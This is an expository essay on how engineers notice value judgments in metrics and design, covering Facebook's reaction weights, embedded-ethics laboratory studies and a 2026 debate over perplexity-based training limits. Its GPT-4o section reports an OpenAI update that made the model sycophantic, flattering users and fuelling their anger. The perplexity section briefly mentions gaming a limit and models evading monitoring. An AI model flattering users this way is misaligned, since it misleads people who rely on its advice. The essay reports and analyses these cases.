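Facebook's own researchers quickly suspected a problem. According to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, a staff member warned that the change could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content" in people's feeds, and so let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replied that it was possible. Merrill and Oremus don't say whether this exchange came just before the change or soon after it, and they describe no test result that overrode the warning. The company had a commercial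 reason to go ahead, and it usually gave high weights to new features it wanted people to use. It could already measure a decline in posting, while the side effects were still a guess.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* fairly objects that the newspaper's account dwells on anger when the higher weight applied to all five new reactions. On this evidence, Facebook rewarded anger unintentionally, by treating love, laughter and anger as the same kind of sign that a post was worth seeing. Mark Zuckerberg encouraged users to click "angry" to show that they disliked something, although the ranking formula counted that click in the post's favour.

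In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. This pattern would have been hard to see in the totals. A 2020 document put angry reactions at 429 million a week, compared with 63 billion likes, so even at five points each, angry reactions would have added up to only about 3 percent of the points from likes.

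From July 2019, employees proposed cutting the weights of the reactions that appeared most often on harmful posts. By then they were openly discussing values. One called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that posts that provoke anger may be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. A lower weight would have hidden some justified anger along with the misinformation. The proposal required executives to be comfortable with valuing emotions differently, and the company dropped it at the last minute. A staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out". Giving angry and loving reactions equal weight is also a judgment about what people should see, though it may have seemed cautious because it avoided explicitly ranking emotions.

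One flaw that employees found that year was simply an error. Facebook tried to suppress harmful posts by halving their scores, but nobody had capped scores. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts scored as much as a billion, and these stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

Facebook changed the weights in 2020, after further research found that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. It cut the weight of every reaction to one and a half likes, then in September cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. According to Merrill and Oremus, the company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, and were just as active as before. Facebook adjusted other signals in the same period, so the angry reaction may not explain all of the improvement. Still,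 the drop in activity that would have justified keeping the old weight did not occur, and the company could have learned this in 2017 by testing a lower weight.

### The GPT-4o update

Facebook took three years to reverse its decision, but OpenAI reversed a similar one within days. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained the update and why its checks failed.

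The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, and changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The two replies about the business plan show how changes that are harmless individually can cause a problem together. If helpfulness has a weight of 1, adding approval with a weight of 0.5 leaves candid reply A ahead, by 1.00 to 0.95. Adding instead a different change that favours the same replies as approval, with a weight of 0.3, also leaves A ahead, by 0.92 to 0.77. With both changes, flattering reply B wins by 1.22 to 1.12, and a team that tested them one at a time would have seen nothing wrong. This example only illustrates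 the mechanism, since OpenAI has not published its weights and not all of its changes were reward signals.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and people seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares the results. But some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said it felt slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

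OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, its published behaviour guidelines discouraged it, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. But none of this had led to a sycophancy test that a model had to take before release. Managers therefore had to choose between good numbers and a few testers' unease, and they went with the numbers, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

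The A/B test was a poor check on this problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same feedback that OpenAI had just started using as a reward. A model trained to win approval will probably do well on a test of approval, much as the hospital algorithm that predicted costs did well when people checked its cost predictions. The test also captured what people liked at the time better than what served them later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

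The decision is hard to place in STIR's terms. Managers openly deliberated about whether to trust a feeling over a measurement. Nobody had described the issue as a choice between pleasing users and being honest with them, so that closely related choice stayed at the de facto stage.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI may have reacted so much faster than Facebook partly because each user can see flattery in a single conversation, whereas no Facebook user could have seen that the feed favoured posts that made people angry.

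OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some updates, to let volunteers try the model first. It added that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Flattering answers had therefore become more harmful while the company kept measuring approval in much the same way. All of this comes from OpenAI's own account, and the promises are not evidence that testers' concerns have since stopped a launch.

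### Which numbers people trust

In *Trust in Data Science*, Passi and Jackson (2018) studied how people in a company decide whether a model's results are good enough to act on. They used the same six months of fieldwork as the CarCorp study and focused on two projects, one on financing for people with poor credit and one on predicting which customers would leave. The company's data science team of eight to eleven people worked with analysts and managers across more than 100 subsidiaries.

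The people in the study readily acknowledged that their data, models and numbers were partial and messy. Their problem was how to proceed anyway. Passi and Jackson describe four recurring sources of tension:

- whether a performance number has one clear meaning
- whether a result has to fit what experienced people already believe
- whether the data are credible
- whether anyone needs to understand how the model works

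They also describe two ways of building enough trust to go ahead. Data scientists reproduced models and results to check them, mostly by technical means. People with different expertise assessed the system together and negotiated over their competing criteria for good performance.

Reproducing a result can reveal a bug, but it will not show that the team is measuring the wrong thing. Rerunning the essay scorer's evaluation would have produced the same kappa every time. Negotiation has a better chance of exposing a value judgment, because a manager who worries about losing customers and an analyst who worries about wasted phone calls want to avoid different mistakes. But it works only for concerns that a participant has, and in a company the participants are mostly employees. OpenAI's expert testers did take part, but they had only an impression to offer, while the evidence on the other side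 was a percentage. Passi and Jackson quote the historian Theodore Porter's description of quantification as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide", which fits a team that approves a launch because the test results were positive.

Teams often borrow metrics from research papers, as the essay-scoring team did, so papers influence which numbers seem authoritative. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, line by line and recorded what each one presented as a merit of its work. They identified 59 values. The most common were performance, generalisation, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work, and novelty. Only 15 percent of the papers explained how the project connected to a need in society, and 1 percent discussed possible negative effects.

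Some of these omissions are reasonable, since a paper about a faster training method may have little bearing on society. What researchers write for reviewers may also differ from what they care about. The newest papers in the sample date from 2019, before NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. But a practitioner choosing a metric from this literature will find very little about who is worse off when the score improves, despite plenty of advice on how to improve it.

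### A metric contested before adoption

In late 2026, people in AI development had an unusually public argument about the side effects of perplexity, a metric of how well a language model predicts text. No company had yet agreed to be bound by the metric.

Developers train such models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Perplexity measures only the result of the first stage. If the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually came next at position *i*, then over *N* tokens its average loss, or log-perplexity, is

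*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

and its perplexity is e^*L*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that most advances in AI come from better prediction, so perplexity could serve as a shared measure for safety standards. He published OpenAI's own figures, although they show competitors where the company stands. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone.

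Such a limit is a threshold like the ones in child protection and sentencing. It can be too strict and delay harmless models, or too loose and let dangerous ones through. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but did not know what they would be, so it is hard to judge how serious either mistake would be.

Davidmanheim objected on the day of the proposal that the companies' figures are not comparable, because Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If OpenAI's software splits the passage into 120 tokens and Anthropic's splits it into 150, the loss per token is 1.0 for OpenAI and 0.8 for Anthropic. A limit that ignored this difference would restrict Anthropic sooner for no good reason. OpenAI employees replied that this was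 easy to adjust for and that nobody had proposed a specific rule yet. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that a third party could fairly easily test every company's models on the same text.

Progress that perplexity doesn't measure is harder to deal with. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the figures behind the first drawback in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped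 GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

The second drawback Kaplan raises is that a company could easily get round the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable as before. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model built never to use the letter Z. The model would assign a probability of zero to any Z in the test text, and because −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite too. An auditor would catch that trick, but might find it much harder to tell whether an unusual choice of training data was meant to evade the limit.

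The third drawback is that a safety limit on improving pretraining could lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

These objections deserve some suspicion because Kaplan works for a competitor, and a naive limit would have applied to its models first. But Pachocki had already named four challenges for the idea, including the difficulty of comparing companies and progress outside pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also raised progress outside pretraining four days before Kaplan did, noting that OpenAI's pretraining figures barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out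 almost three years later.

The main dispute is whether an imperfect limit is better than none. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that models with the same perplexity have improved about 52 percent as fast as the best models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. That estimate comes from models whose weights anyone can download. If it also holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could slow progress by at most about half. Larsen and colleagues would accept such a partial slowdown, because they think AI development urgently needs to slow down and that the companies could improve a flawed standard later. They worry more that developers would keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance very quickly once somebody lifted or broke the limit.

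People found these side effects within two weeks, probably because the proposal was public and the companies it would restrict had the expertise and motive to look for problems. But the students who rewrote their essays 60 times could not have read a paper on quadratic weighted kappa and objected to the tool before their schools bought it.

According to 凤凰网, Kaplan suggests tracking a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research, in addition to loss. Companies using all four measures would have to decide what to do when one indicated danger and the others did not. Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki's proposal does not specify who would adjudicate.

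## How engineers come to notice: evidence from laboratories

Few technical choices get a public argument like the one over perplexity. If anyone notices a value judgment before deployment, it is usually someone on the team. The closest evidence of how that happens comes from social scientists who joined laboratories and watched people make decisions. Most also tried to influence those decisions, which makes their results harder to interpret.

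### Privacy at a phone-sensing laboratory

The Center for Embedded Networked Sensing (CENS), at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote software that used mobile phones to collect data about people and their surroundings. One application recorded a person's location every thirty seconds to estimate their carbon footprint and exposure to air pollution. That makes 2,880 readings a day, enough to show where the person slept, worked and went in between.

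CENS hired Katie Shilton, a doctoral student in information studies, to help its team of about thirty deal with privacy. In *Technology Development with an Agenda*, Shilton (2010) describes spending at least ten hours a week there as both a team member and an observer, and interviewing 27 students, staff and faculty. Shilton openly argued for particular values, namely that users should control their own data, keep reviewing what they shared, and be able to understand what the data revealed about them, and that designers should collect only what a project needed.

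The designers had little reason to think about any of this, though they didn't object to it. The graduate students' job was to build new systems and publish quickly, so they concentrated on algorithms and storage. When Shilton asked who was in charge of a project's data, the answers were often unclear.

Shilton's (2011) dissertation, *Building Values into the Design of Pervasive Mobile Technologies*, defines a values lever as a work practice that opens a conversation about social values and helps a team agree to treat them as design criteria. It names eight, which did not work equally well: testing on oneself, working across disciplines, designing around constraints, seeking feedback from users, advocacy by leaders, dealing with institutional requirements, advocacy by a values specialist, and gaining funding.

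One of the most effective ways for engineers to notice value questions was to test applications on themselves. Like most developers, the CENS team tried out new applications on each other to find bugs, so the sensitive data they collected now described their own meals, sleep and exercise. One student carried a colleague's location tracker for a week or two, and the colleague teased the student for never leaving home. The student began to feel watched and to want to go out more. Another developer, who had been unconcerned about privacy, took part in a pilot of a health application and wrote to the team, "I now understand how critical privacy is".

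But developers differ from the people who will use their product. The student with the tracker felt safe because the colleagues had no interest in anyone's movements, but said the same system would be frightening if a company ran it. Someone with trustworthy colleagues and an uneventful week may see nothing wrong with a tracker that would endanger a person hiding from a violent partner.

Statisticians had a similar effect in a different way. They came to the weekly meetings, and the engineers regarded them as part of the team. Shilton (2015), in *That's Not An Architecture Problem!*, recalls that they led discussions about which data were useful and meaningful to collect. A team that asks a seemingly technical question, such as whether it needs a reading every thirty seconds, is also deciding how closely to follow people. The discussions then moved to how to present, share and protect the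 data.

Users were a less reliable source. Shilton and Anderson's *Blended, not Bossy* describes focus groups with Los Angeles cyclists about an application that would record their routes, including where they lived and worked. Very few raised privacy, and some developers took this as evidence that cyclists didn't care about it. But the prototypes showed only the screens, and nothing in them suggested that someone could easily share, steal or sell the stored routes.

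The university's ethics board, which approves research on people, forced some conversations about privacy, but students mostly saw it as a hurdle and left much of the application writing to an administrator. One student was amused that the board had approved what the student considered the most invasive project possible, and had complained only that some forms weren't in a locked cabinet. After that, the student had "no respect for them" and saw no point in putting effort into an application.

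CENS had more success with a requirement of its own. To borrow phones for a study, students had to write consent forms and consider letting participants inspect and delete their data. This requirement and the board's were both compulsory, but students could hand the board's paperwork to someone else, while they would have to build any delete function themselves.

Fewer ethical concerns also surfaced in projects with little funding and only two or three developers, who worked by email and informal chats. Well-funded projects had larger teams and formal weekly meetings, which statisticians, laboratory leaders and Shilton often attended. This comparison cannot separate the effect of money from the effect of who attended, but it suggests that small early projects, where most choices are still open, are the least likely to have anyone asking about them.

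Leaders' influence was hard to measure. Many faculty members cared about privacy, but only two interviewees acknowledged being swayed by an adviser, and most students insisted they had reached their views on their own. Shilton did not entirely believe the students, because she had watched advisers use their authority and control of funding to redirect projects.

### From a side issue to the Personal Data Vault

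One computer science student had avoided privacy because it seemed to mean choosing security protocols, which the student found dull. When Shilton and others at CENS defined privacy as giving people control over their data, the student found it exciting because it called for designing new services. Privacy had become a problem an engineer could solve and publish on, rather than a reason to collect less data or go slower.

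The main result was the Personal Data Vault. Early CENS systems sent data straight from the phone to the servers of whoever ran the application. The vault added a protected online store in between, controlled by the person carrying the phone, who could gather and interpret the data before deciding what to pass on. In 2010 the vault was still under development, with plans to use it in several CENS projects, and a paper on it appeared at a computing conference that year.

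Shilton proposes four signs that an intervention like this has succeeded:

- the advocate has gone from outsider to member of the team
- the team's conversations have changed
- designers see values as a source of ideas and no longer just as a constraint
- the technology itself is different

Only the last of these four is a change in the work, since a team could show the first three and still ship the software it would have shipped anyway. CENS showed all four, although the vault was still under development and had not yet protected anybody.

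Designers also noticed some values more readily than others. They took up privacy partly because computer science already had courses and conferences on it. Power and social inequality were much harder to raise, because designers had no familiar technical problem to connect them to. The laboratory's priorities also influenced Shilton, the advocate, who once suggested that a health project track people's location continuously instead of letting them tag selected places, and was surprised to have proposed it. The change would have made a useful new result possible, but it went against the principle of collecting only the data needed. Shilton recommends that advocates report to someone outside the laboratory and perhaps serve fixed terms.

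An advocate can also spot value judgments that don't look like ethics questions. Shilton and Anderson describe a later project to build home blood tests, in which colleagues asked the engineers about the scale a phone would use to display vitamin levels. A slightly low reading looks alarming on a narrow scale and normal on a wide one. Choosing the scale therefore means weighing needless worry against missed deficiencies, much as setting a threshold does.

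### Four questions about one decision

Erik Fisher developed a method that starts from researchers' own decisions rather than from a list of values like the one Shilton brought to CENS. American law required nanotechnology research to take society's concerns into account but did not make clear how. Fisher spent 33 months with an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado working out a way to do this, which he called midstream modulation. "Midstream" refers to the research stage, between funding decisions upstream and regulation downstream. "Modulation" means adjusting the research as it goes along.

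An "embedded humanist", a scholar from the humanities or social sciences, joins the laboratory and meets regularly with individual researchers, usually for about twelve weeks. At each meeting, the two fill in a sheet with four boxes about a decision the researcher is currently making. Anthony Stavrianakis, in *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)*, recounts the case that Fisher used to teach the method. The table shows this case beside an invented session with the analyst who left the patient model's threshold at 0.5.

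| Box | What goes in it | Fisher's engineer | The patient-model analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | A situation that calls for a decision | The experimental material is "messy" | The model needs a threshold before it can enrol anyone |
| Considerations | Whatever bears on the decision | The laboratory director's design names this material and no other | The software's default is 0.5, and nurses are scarce |
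| Alternatives | The available courses of action | Carry on, or look for another material | Keep 0.5, or try a lower threshold |
| Outcome | What the researcher does | After a few weeks, a switch to a material better for both the experiment and the environment | Still open |

The engineer was a doctoral student who had inherited the experimental design, so at first they seemed to have nothing to decide. The remark about the mess could easily have stayed a complaint, but writing it down as an opportunity led the engineer to ask what else they could use, and returning to that question over several weeks gave them time to find an answer. The switch then led to a new line of research for the whole laboratory.

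Asking how the settings in the third box differ leads the analyst directly to the patients each setting would leave out, so the humanist never has to mention ethics.

### Changes in awareness and changes in the work

In the first test of the method, Fisher worked with three graduate engineers for twelve weeks. According to *nanotechnology and society*, a summary of the experiment, the engineers became aware that they could adjust their decisions in response to social concerns, and the meetings did not hamper their research. Fisher did not try to change any decisions, but one of the three engineers changed several. Even if the three had been a random sample of engineers, this result would be compatible with anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent of engineers changing their decisions.

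The clearest example of a hidden value comes from Schuurbiers, who used the method with biologists in the Netherlands and Arizona. One student needed a gene to insert into a microorganism and could take it from a human or a mouse. The student and supervisors discussed technical matters, such as how well each gene would work and whether the result would be new. The student did not mention until a meeting with Schuurbiers that the mouse gene had felt "safer", because using the human one would mean putting a piece of a person into a microbe. The student had thought about this "subconsciously" but never carefully.

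In STIR's terms, a value had shaped the choice at the de facto stage, and talking about it moved the student to the reflexive stage. The gene stayed the same, but the conversation brought out an inconsistency, since the student would have minded less if a machine had synthesised the same human sequence.

Schuurbiers's laboratories did change, but in a more mundane way. At a group meeting in Arizona, Schuurbiers pointed out that people were opening cupboards with the gloves they wore to protect themselves from a toxic chemical, and the group started arguing about safety rules, including the one about lab coats. A few days later several members were wearing their coats again. One had kept a clean, ironed coat on a chair all along and put it on after seeing a colleague in one. The discussion made it less embarrassing to follow a rule they already knew, but it didn't lead anyone to discover a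 value.

Fisher himself questioned how much such examples proved. Stavrianakis describes a 2010 workshop at which Schuurbiers presented the gene conversation and another in which a student was led to think about the long-term future of synthetic biology. Fisher dismissed the second as showing only that people saw some use in the exercise. The first struck Fisher as "potentially interesting", but when Fisher asked whether the thought had lasted or affected anything later, Schuurbiers had only hunches. In the published study, Schuurbiers answers that these discussions are valuable mainly for the reflection itself, and that the students had not met anything like it in their ethics courses.

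Both positions are reasonable, but they address different questions. Learning to notice moral reasons may be worth an hour a week to a doctoral student whatever happens to the gene, but it matters to a patient whom a model leaves out only if somebody changes the threshold.

University students have more freedom than most employees, so a test in industry was an important next step. In *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry*, Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012) report on five researchers at DSM, a Dutch company with more than 22,000 employees. All five worked on a yeast that would make a chemical from renewable materials instead of oil. Flipse met each of them for ten weekly sessions, with an interview before and after. He also added economic considerations to Fisher's sheet, because a company cannot ignore them.

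| Researcher's job | First interview | Last interview | What the researcher did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics | Could name no ethical or social issue from the past year | Named objections to genetic modification, and the aim of a greener process | Changed arguments to win permission to speak at a conference |
| Computer modelling | Said the project leader had the final say on research direction | Said the team decided jointly | Looked for more convincing arguments for a preferred method |
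| Fermentation | Thought sustainability was probably a goal | Was sure it was | Organised a symposium for colleagues on communicating results |
| Purification | Said the process should be as green as possible | Said much the same, in more detail | Decided to gather evidence in favour of a certain machine |
| Quality control | Could think of no ethical, social or legal aspect | Named the comparison of environmental impact | Concluded that outsiders should check the sustainability figures, as DSM has them do |

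Flipse and colleagues conclude that all five researchers became more aware of the social and ethical side of their work. The evidence is good for those in genetics and quality control, who had nothing to say at first, but weak for the one in purification, who already worked on measuring the product's environmental impact and gave nearly the same answer both times.

The changes in the work were mostly in how people argued, and none of the reported decisions had yet altered the yeast. The geneticist had wanted to present results for the sake of science, but the business side thought this would reveal too much. Over the following weeks, the geneticist argued instead that presenting them would show the market that DSM's process was greener, and got permission. The geneticist used this social consideration deliberately, but did so to persuade managers. Flipse had also discussed the matter with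 the executives in the meantime, which may have contributed to their decision.

Fisher later directed the STIR programme, which placed ten doctoral students in two laboratories each, and the method eventually spread to more than 30 laboratories. *STIR*, the programme's annual report (Fisher and Guston, 2012), separates learning from changes in practice. The most common kind of learning was discovering that there was anything to decide. A laboratory director told Shannon Conley, one of the students, "We don't really make decisions around here", and a researcher in that laboratory later looked up from the four boxes and said, "I guess this really is a decision!"

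Some laboratories also changed how they worked. One researcher was studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates, which matters to anyone who eats from them. The researcher had found no nanoparticles on the plates after the wet part of the cycle. After a discussion with the embedded student, the researcher also examined the dry part, and the results were revealing.

At another laboratory, Bastien Miorin asked an environmental engineer how the group disposed of its nanomaterials. The engineer called the conversation "a waste of time" and dismissed the idea that the public might worry. Soon afterwards the engineer stopped putting the materials in the municipal waste and called a meeting about whether to treat them as hazardous. The group could not decide, and the engineer concluded that they had found a gap in policy. This is probably the best case in the programme,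 because someone noticed that the old practice put an unknown risk on other people, and the practice stopped before anybody had worked out how large the risk was.

Fisher and Guston give examples rather than a count, so readers can't tell how often awareness led to a change. A year and a half after Schuurbiers left Arizona, the laboratory director said that only some of the changes had lasted. The ones that lasted were connected to a student's own reasons for doing the research.

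Later work has not always distinguished between the two kinds of result. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* describes a scientist who at first saw talking to the public as a costly distraction, but by the twelfth week was planning specific activities. The paper classes this as deliberate modulation, the most advanced stage, although the activities were still plans.

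### Would they have noticed anyway?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from receptive laboratories. The laboratory leaders in Shilton's study already cared about privacy, and Shilton says that their support was critical and that the mix of personalities would be hard to reproduce. DSM's managers agreed to the study after hearing that it might encourage creative thinking. The five researchers could have declined, but none did. Laboratories that expect awkward questions about their work can refuse to host such studies.

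Hosts can also limit the questions an embedded scholar raises. Schuurbiers acknowledges that the scholar is a guest, who cannot let criticism spoil good relations and has no authority in a strong disagreement about values. The researchers' goodwill depended partly on practical help. One student found a calculation error while preparing to explain the work, and another saw from a diagram of the project that it had too many lines of research to keep up. Schuurbiers argues that such benefits make researchers willing to listen to the scholar on larger matters, and that they may ignore outside critics who offer none.

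The observer is also part of the intervention, because an hour a week with an attentive listener might change how people talk about their work, whatever the listener asks. Flipse and colleagues raise this possibility, and also that participants learned which answers would please the observer. They reply that participants acted as well as talked, citing the geneticist's new arguments and the symposium. That is a fair answer to doubts about sincerity, but it cannot show whether the four boxes or the attention made the difference. To find out, someone would have to give other researchers the same weekly hour with a friendly outsider who asked only about technical matters.

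Schuurbiers did not meet four of the students weekly. Comparing their final answers with the others' would be the nearest substitute, but Schuurbiers did not publish that comparison.

Shilton has a stronger reply, at least for some of the levers. The CENS team was testing software on itself and working with statisticians before anyone thought of these practices as ways to raise ethical questions, and Shilton later saw both lead to similar conversations in an internet-architecture project. But Shilton was present on both projects, and engineers may be quicker to mention privacy when a privacy specialist is on the mailing list.

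The people running these studies also wanted them to succeed. Fisher told the doctoral students that one aim was to "give the lie" to the idea that social scientists slow research down. Stavrianakis, one of those students, makes the more basic objection that the method only helps scientists do better what they already meant to do. The humanist brings no outside goal and reflects the laboratory's own concerns back to it, so nobody is in a position to ask whether the research should go ahead.

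Stavrianakis used the sheet more than a hundred times at a laboratory in Basel. In one session, a researcher, Giovanni, was working out how to bring a new antibiotic to market. Under "considerations", they wrote that few drug companies were investing in antibiotics, though worsening resistance would change that. Under "alternatives", Giovanni suggested making enough of the drug for clinical trials, to attract a partner, or going to cosmetics companies, since the drug also worked against acne. The project had begun as a way to save lives and might end up treating acne, but Giovanni saw no conflict. Stavrianakis typed up the sheet and gave Giovanni a copy, hoping to provoke further thought. About a week later, Giovanni reported a job offer from a large drug company.

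Giovanni already understood the constraints and the options well. The sheet helps people who have not noticed a choice, but it does little for those who have noticed it and are content, or who can do nothing about it. Fisher answers that laboratories largely govern themselves and that attempts to control them from outside had been ineffective, so influence has to begin with what researchers care about. Fisher was not entirely comfortable with this and wondered aloud whether the programme was "simply doing the modern project better".

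It is also unclear whether engineers keep noticing value questions after the outsider leaves. Flipse and colleagues report that Wynne (2011), in *Lab Work Goes Social, and Vice Versa*, asked whether such meetings could become a permanent part of how organisations innovate, and suggested holding them higher up the hierarchy. Most of the DSM researchers first saw the sessions as an extra, but by the end they largely regarded them as part of their job. Their managers saw the value for individuals but had hoped for a more obvious benefit to the company. Shilton and Anderson, who have worked as advocates on several projects, call the role expensive and privileged.

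### Embedded ethics in AI projects

Ethicists and social scientists in Munich have taken a similar approach to AI, which they call embedded ethics. They have worked alongside engineers on care robots for more than four years, and in 2025 they published a toolbox of methods for healthcare AI projects, including workshops, interviews with team members and analyses of bias. Unlike Fisher's four boxes, an analysis of bias can provide evidence that the engineers lack. A weekly conversation might have led the builders of the hospital algorithm to wonder about using cost, but it could not have replaced the comparison with medical records.

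A toolbox gives a team things to try, but finding out whether engineers who use it choose differently takes a different kind of study. The laboratories described here worked on phone sensing, nanotechnology and biotechnology, and most were in universities. An AI company preparing a release has less time than a doctoral student choosing a gene. At OpenAI, managers approved the GPT-4o update after testers had already noticed that something was off about the model.

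A 2024 proposal for ethnographic audit trails would give the observer another job, keeping field notes on how a team makes its decisions so that someone can examine them later. Notes taken at the time could show whether anyone chose a threshold on purpose, which an audit of the system's outputs cannot. They would also give engineers a reason to be careful about what they said. The student who admitted feeling uneasy about a human gene was talking to a guest with no power over the project, and might have kept quiet in front of an auditor.

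## Why a noticed problem often goes no further

Once Fisher's engineer saw that the choice of material was open, changing it took only a few weeks. But many practitioners who see a problem do nothing about it, pass it to someone else, or turn it into a narrower technical task. Some work so far from the people a system will affect that they don't regard the problem as theirs. Others want to act but have no authority over the product, or work on projects that keep social questions apart from the technical work.

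### Distance from use

From 2011 to 2014, Shilton observed a team from ten American universities that was redesigning the basic architecture of the internet. In the team's design, Named Data Networking (NDN), a computer requests data by name instead of contacting a particular machine, and servers throughout the network store copies of the data. Shilton interviewed nine lead researchers, two students and two staff members, and took more than 50 hours of field notes.

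When privacy, intellectual freedom or equity came up, team members often said the matter belonged to another layer of the technology. "This is not an NDN problem; it's an applications problem," one lead researcher wrote in an email. Other network architects told Shilton much the same, and engineers tended to believe that policy could deal with social problems later.

Sometimes they were probably right, since the maker of an email program can decide how long to keep messages without help from the network. But the team also had to decide whether the names attached to data should come from real-world institutions. Such names would make it easier to check where data came from, but also easier to give priority to data from powerful institutions. An application running on the network could do little about that priority.

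Distance also made it harder to notice problems in time. When staff ran webcams over the new network in their own office, they realised that a network that copies everything would also copy pictures of them. Self-testing of this kind had worked well at CENS. But here the team had to make its main decisions about routing and data names before it could build any applications, and the first prototypes arrived in the project's third year.

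Software engineers create some of this distance on purpose by building large systems from modules, self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing how they work. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects about the harm their work might do. Most readily acknowledged possible harms but thought that dealing with them was someone else's job.

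One engineer built machine translation demos from existing components to show off speed and accuracy. He knew that translations can be biased (software may assume that every doctor is a man). But he didn't think anyone would check his output for bias, he expected the next engineer to know about the problem, and he held the client who deployed the service ultimately responsible. A client could just as easily assume that the developers had already checked. Widder and Nafus thought he was describing the situation as he saw it, not making excuses.

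Another interviewee led the technical work at a company that provides virtual-reality services to the defence industry. He was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, though he was sometimes pulled into those conversations. The company was changing its process to keep him out of them. An engineer kept away from customers is unlikely to hear how they use the product, so he has less reason to object to it. This interviewee did have some control over harm because his company chose its customers carefully, whereas engineers who make general-purpose tools usually don't know who their users are.

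Modular work therefore affects what people know as well as what they feel responsible for. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder and Nafus explain that modular work splits up the knowledge people would need to think about ethics, so that nobody sees both the data a system came from and the setting where it is used. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that suppliers may, for commercial reasons, withhold what they know about risks, and that some risks arise only when several companies' components interact. In that case, every engineer could check their own part thoroughly and still miss the problem.

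### Ethics staff who can only persuade

Large technology companies have hired people to raise these problems. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. Of these, 21 had worked on ethics or "responsible AI" at technology and consulting firms, and the other four worked in machine learning without that focus.

Ethics staff said that engineers and product managers were mostly friendly. But few ethics staff could require a team to do anything, so they had to win over one team at a time. Dave, who worked on trust and safety, tried to find out who on a team had the most influence before presenting results. Kate rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams, and instead offered to help them make a better product. These methods worked with some teams but not others, so whether anyone fixed a problem could depend on who was involved.

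When managers refused to fix a problem, the usual reason was the launch date. Teams often consulted ethics staff after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when a serious change would mean missing a deadline. According to Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), ethics staff sometimes asked for a delay to fix a problem, and the manager in charge refused. Managers and engineers also earned promotions by launching products and improving the company's main metrics, so a delay could hurt their own chances of promotion.

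James, a doctoral student, interned at a company that made its money from user engagement. His team studied whether to add friction, features that slow people down to limit harm. To persuade the company, the team had to show that it would lose more money without the friction than with it. James never saw anyone produce evidence that strong, so the company kept putting engagement first.

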